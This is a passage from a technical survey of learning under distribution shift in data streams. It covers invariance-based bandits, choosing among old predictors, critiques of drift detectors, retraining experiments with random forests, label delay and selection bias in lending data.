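ISD still needs all three kinds of completeness (the relevant variables, varied conditions and enough labels), although most of the labels can be old. It also assumes that the fixed directions will stay fixed and uncorrelated with the others.

### Decisions that determine which labels arrive

In some streams, the system's own choices determine which labels it gets. A website that shows each visitor one of five articles records whether the visitor clicks on that article but gets no information about the other four. Statisticians call this a *contextual bandit* problem. They measure performance by *regret*, the total reward lost over T rounds compared with always choosing the best action.

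LinUCB, a standard method, fits a linear model of the reward and picks the action with the highest plausible reward, given the uncertainty in the estimates. It therefore tries actions whose rewards are uncertain. If the model has p coefficients and the relationship it estimates is stable, its regret over T rounds grows in proportion to p√T, apart from logarithmic factors.

*Invariance-Based Dynamic Regret Minimization* (Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister, 2026) combines LinUCB with ISD. The resulting method, ISD-linUCB, estimates the fixed part from T₀ past rounds and explores only the changing directions. Its regret over T rounds grows in proportion to p_res·√T, where p_res is the number of changing directions, provided T₀ is sufficiently larger than T. With ten coefficients, two of them changing, this rate is a fifth of LinUCB's. Lazzaretto et al. also prove that, under these assumptions, no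 algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

The past rounds must have explored every direction. If the website never showed sports articles to older visitors, we cannot learn from its records how those visitors respond to them. The more serious error in the decomposition is classifying a changing direction as fixed, which leaves an outdated coefficient in the model. The opposite error wastes some exploration.

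The evidence comes only from simulations. With two changing directions, 2,000 past rounds and 100 new ones, the method's regret stayed roughly constant as the total number of coefficients rose from three to ten, while LinUCB's rose steadily. This test gave the method the correct directions. In another, it had to estimate them from 1,000 to 8,000 past rounds, and its regret over 500 new rounds was still below LinUCB's. The reward relationship stayed constant during the new rounds in all these tests, so they show the benefit of having fewer coefficients to learn after a change, but not how the method performs under drift during use. Lazzaretto and colleagues suggest adding a sliding window to handle such drift.

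### When invariance beats using the new labels directly

Someone with n labels from the new distribution could ignore the old data and fit a new model. If the model has d coefficients, its added error is about d·s²/n. A predictor trained on old data has an added error ε that does not depend on n, so it is better as long as n is below about d·s²/ε. The difficulty is knowing which old predictor to trust.

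An example by Kostin and colleagues has two causes of Y and two effects:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise

X₃ = Y + noise

X₄ = Y + noise

All noise terms have variance 1. In the new data, the means of X₁ and X₂ rise by t, and X₃ is also higher by t, on average, than it was in the old data for the same value of Y. The relationship between X₄ and Y doesn't change. The table lists each predictor's squared error on the new data after training on unlimited old data.

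| Inputs used | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| X₁, X₂ and X₄ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X₁ | 2.00 | 3.00 | 11.00 |

For shifts below about 1.2, the predictor with all four inputs is best, although it is not invariant. For larger shifts, the predictor with X₁, X₂ and X₄ is best. If only X₁ varied between the old environments, ICP would return X₁ alone, which is the worst choice in the table. X₁ is a true cause, but leaving out X₂ makes it an unobserved cause.

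With enough labels, a new model could reach an error of 0.33, which is 0.17 lower than that of the best invariant predictor. Fitting the new model on n labels adds an error of about d·s²/n, where d is 5 (four inputs and an intercept) and s² is 0.33. This added error falls to 0.17 at about ten labels, so the invariant predictor is better with fewer than ten. The real threshold for switching to a new model is somewhat higher, because least squares does worse than the rule predicts when labels are this few.

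Since nobody knows t in advance, Kostin and colleagues propose a procedure that chooses among the candidates:

1. Train one predictor on the old data for each candidate set of inputs.
2. Fit a new model to half of the new labels, and discard every candidate whose predictions differ too much from it. If none is left, use the new model.
3. Combine the remaining candidates with the help of the other half, discard those that differ too much from the combination, and repeat until nothing changes.

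The second step limits the damage if all the candidates are bad, because the guaranteed error is at most a constant factor worse than the rate for fitting a new model. The procedure can beat that rate only if the gaps in error between good and bad candidates exceed roughly log(M)/n, where M is the number of candidates left after the second step. The theorem also requires on the order of d·log d new labels, so "few labels" still means more labels than inputs. But with favourable gaps, this number does not increase with the accuracy required, while fitting a new model takes about d/ε labels to get within ε of the best possible error.

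Large shifts widen these gaps, and knowing some of the causal structure shortens the list of candidates. Old data cannot always narrow the list. In a test on the activity of ten genes, ICP accepted no set of inputs, probably because of unobserved variables, so Kostin and colleagues had to start with all 512 possible sets. In a stream, the new distribution also keeps changing, so labels go out of date while the analyst collects them, a difficulty their theory does not cover.

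### What a drift detector measures

One can update a model only when a *drift detector* raises an alarm, instead of continuously. Most detectors compare an earlier window of the stream with a later one. Gower-Winter and colleagues argue that this makes drift detection ill-posed, because the result depends on which windows are compared as well as on the process that produces the data.

In their example, a variable has a standard deviation of 1 and its average rises from 0 to 10 over 100 steps. To compare the first step with the last, one has to estimate each distribution from a window of steps. Splitting the record in the middle gives averages of about 2.5 and 7.5, so the two ends look closer than they are. Splitting it after step 90 gives a good estimate of the end (9.5) but a poor one of the start (4.5). The right split depends on how the process changes, which is what the detector is supposed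 to measure.

Shorter windows do not always solve the problem, because estimates from them are noisy. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 85% between two windows. Each window needs about 350 labelled cases for the drop to be twice its standard error. By the time that many labels are available, the relationship may have changed again.

Real streams also rarely come with a list of true changes, so nobody can check most alarms. Researchers often defend a detector instead by showing that a model becomes more accurate when it restarts at the detector's alarms. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this a logical fallacy, since frequent restarts can improve accuracy even if the alarms are meaningless. In their experiments, Naive Bayes, a simple classifier, had a better median rank when it restarted on a fixed schedule than when it used any one of three detectors, but a worse median rank than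 with either of the other two detectors tested.

The argument is strongest against claims that drift happened at a particular moment. Sequential ICP tests a well-defined hypothesis, that one relationship holds throughout a record, and the test has a known rate of false rejections whatever segments it compares. A rejection is therefore evidence that the model's assumptions fail somewhere in the record, but it does not show when the change happened or how to repair the model.

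### Retraining and forgetting

*Retraining* adds new cases, while *forgetting* removes old ones. A sliding window does both, so it is hard to tell which one helps. Gower-Winter and colleagues separated the two on 11 real or partly real streams, using random forests, which combine many decision trees. One forest never changed after the first 100 cases. They retrained the other two from scratch after every block of new cases, one on only the latest block and the other on all the data so far. A block had 50 cases on most streams, 500 on the insect streams and 5,000 on the forest-cover stream.

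They also tested an adaptive forest that learns from each case as soon as its label arrives and replaces trees that perform poorly. The last column of the table shows its accuracy when it too had to wait for a whole block of labels.

| Stream | Never retrained | Latest block | All data | Adaptive, immediate labels | Adaptive, labels in blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 62.6% | 81.9% | 78.2% | 88.3% | 81.1% |
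| Insects, abrupt change | 55.8% | 69.8% | 63.2% | 71.4% | 66.7% |
| Insects, gradual change | 19.3% | 58.4% | 55.0% | 58.7% | 56.8% |
| Forest cover | 67.3% | 78.1% | 78.7% | 89.4% | 69.7% |
| Keystrokes | 51.9% | 81.7% | 82.3% | 87.4% | 77.0% |
| Weather | 72.8% | 72.1% | 79.1% | 78.1% | 77.2% |

Retraining on all the data beat the fixed forest on all 11 streams. Training only on the latest block was more accurate than keeping everything on only the first three streams in the table. On the other eight, keeping everything was more accurate, though sometimes by less than one point. This fits the window bound. If drift is slow or affects only part of the relationship, the noise from a small sample adds more error than the outdated cases do. A flexible model may also be able to distinguish old cases from new ones by their inputs. Every method used default settings, so tuning could change some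 of the rankings.

Retraining can also be combined with invariant learning, as in the malware detector that needed fewer updates with TIF.

### Labels that arrive late

When the adaptive forest had to wait for labels, its accuracy fell on all 11 streams, by about five points on average. With the delay, the better of the two retrained forests was more accurate than the adaptive forest on every stream, though one couldn't know in advance which of the two would be better. The adaptive forest's largest drop, almost 20 points, was on the forest-cover data. Repeating the last label on that stream is right 91.4% of the time, more often than any trained model. Much of the advantage of immediate labels there probably came from this similarity between neighbouring cases and had little to do with drift.

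A delay can be added to the window bound. If labels arrive L steps late, the oldest case in the window is w + L steps old, and the bound becomes

p·s²/w + (d·(w + L))²

| Delay L | Best window, p = 20 | Bound, p = 20 | Best window, p = 4 | Bound, p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 0.65 | 27 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 34 | 1.29 | 17 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 28 | 2.35 | 13 | 1.58 |

A delay makes the best window shorter, because each additional old case does more harm. It also makes adaptation less worthwhile. Suppose the changing part of ISD explains 0.5 of the variance in Y, so that leaving it out adds an error of 0.5. Adapting four coefficients adds less error than that if labels are immediate, but with a delay of 50 steps the bound is 0.68, and predicting from the fixed part alone may be safer.

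### Labels for only some of the cases

A bank observes repayment only for the applicants it accepts. If acceptance depends only on the recorded inputs, P(Y|X) is the same among accepted applicants as among all applicants. The labels are then valid but may be missing for some kinds of applicant. If acceptance also depends on something unrecorded that affects repayment, the labels are misleading.

For example, among applicants with the same recorded inputs, half might have secure jobs and repay with probability 0.95, while the other half repay with probability 0.60, so 77.5% would repay overall. A loan officer who asks about jobs in an interview accepts 90% of the first group and 30% of the second. Among accepted applicants, 86% repay. If the officer becomes stricter and accepts only 10% of the second group, that figure rises to 92%. A drift detector could raise an alarm and a retrained model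 would predict a higher repayment rate, although the applicants have not changed.

The table applies this reasoning to each method. The study by Gower-Winter and colleagues directly tested only the effect of delay on retraining and on adaptive forests. The other entries are inferred from how the methods work.

| Method | If labels are late | If only some cases get labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential ICP | Says nothing about the period after the last label | May mistake a new selection rule for a change in Y and reject stable inputs |
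| ISD | The fixed part is unaffected, but the changing part is out of date | Selection can bias both parts and make their directions correlated |
| ISD-linUCB | Chooses actions from outdated estimates | Handles its own choices, if past choices explored every direction |
| Choosing among old predictors | Picks the best one for an earlier period | Picks the best one for the labelled cases |
| Detector that uses labels | Raises the alarm late | May react to a change in selection |
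| Detector that uses only inputs | Is unaffected, but misses changes in P(Y\|X) alone | Is unaffected, with the same blind spot |
| Retraining on all data | Lacks the newest relationship | Repeats the selection bias of the whole history |
| Retraining on the latest block | Loses most of its advantage if drift is fast | Follows the latest selection rule |

Collecting more labels from accepted applicants does not remove selection bias. The bank could instead accept a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject and give their labels more weight in training. The stricter officer rejects half of all applicants. Only 10% of those rejected have secure jobs, so about 64% of a random sample of them would repay. Averaging this with the 91.5% among accepted applicants gives about 77.5%, the correct figure for all applicants. The cost of this method is the money the bank loses when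 applicants in the sample default.
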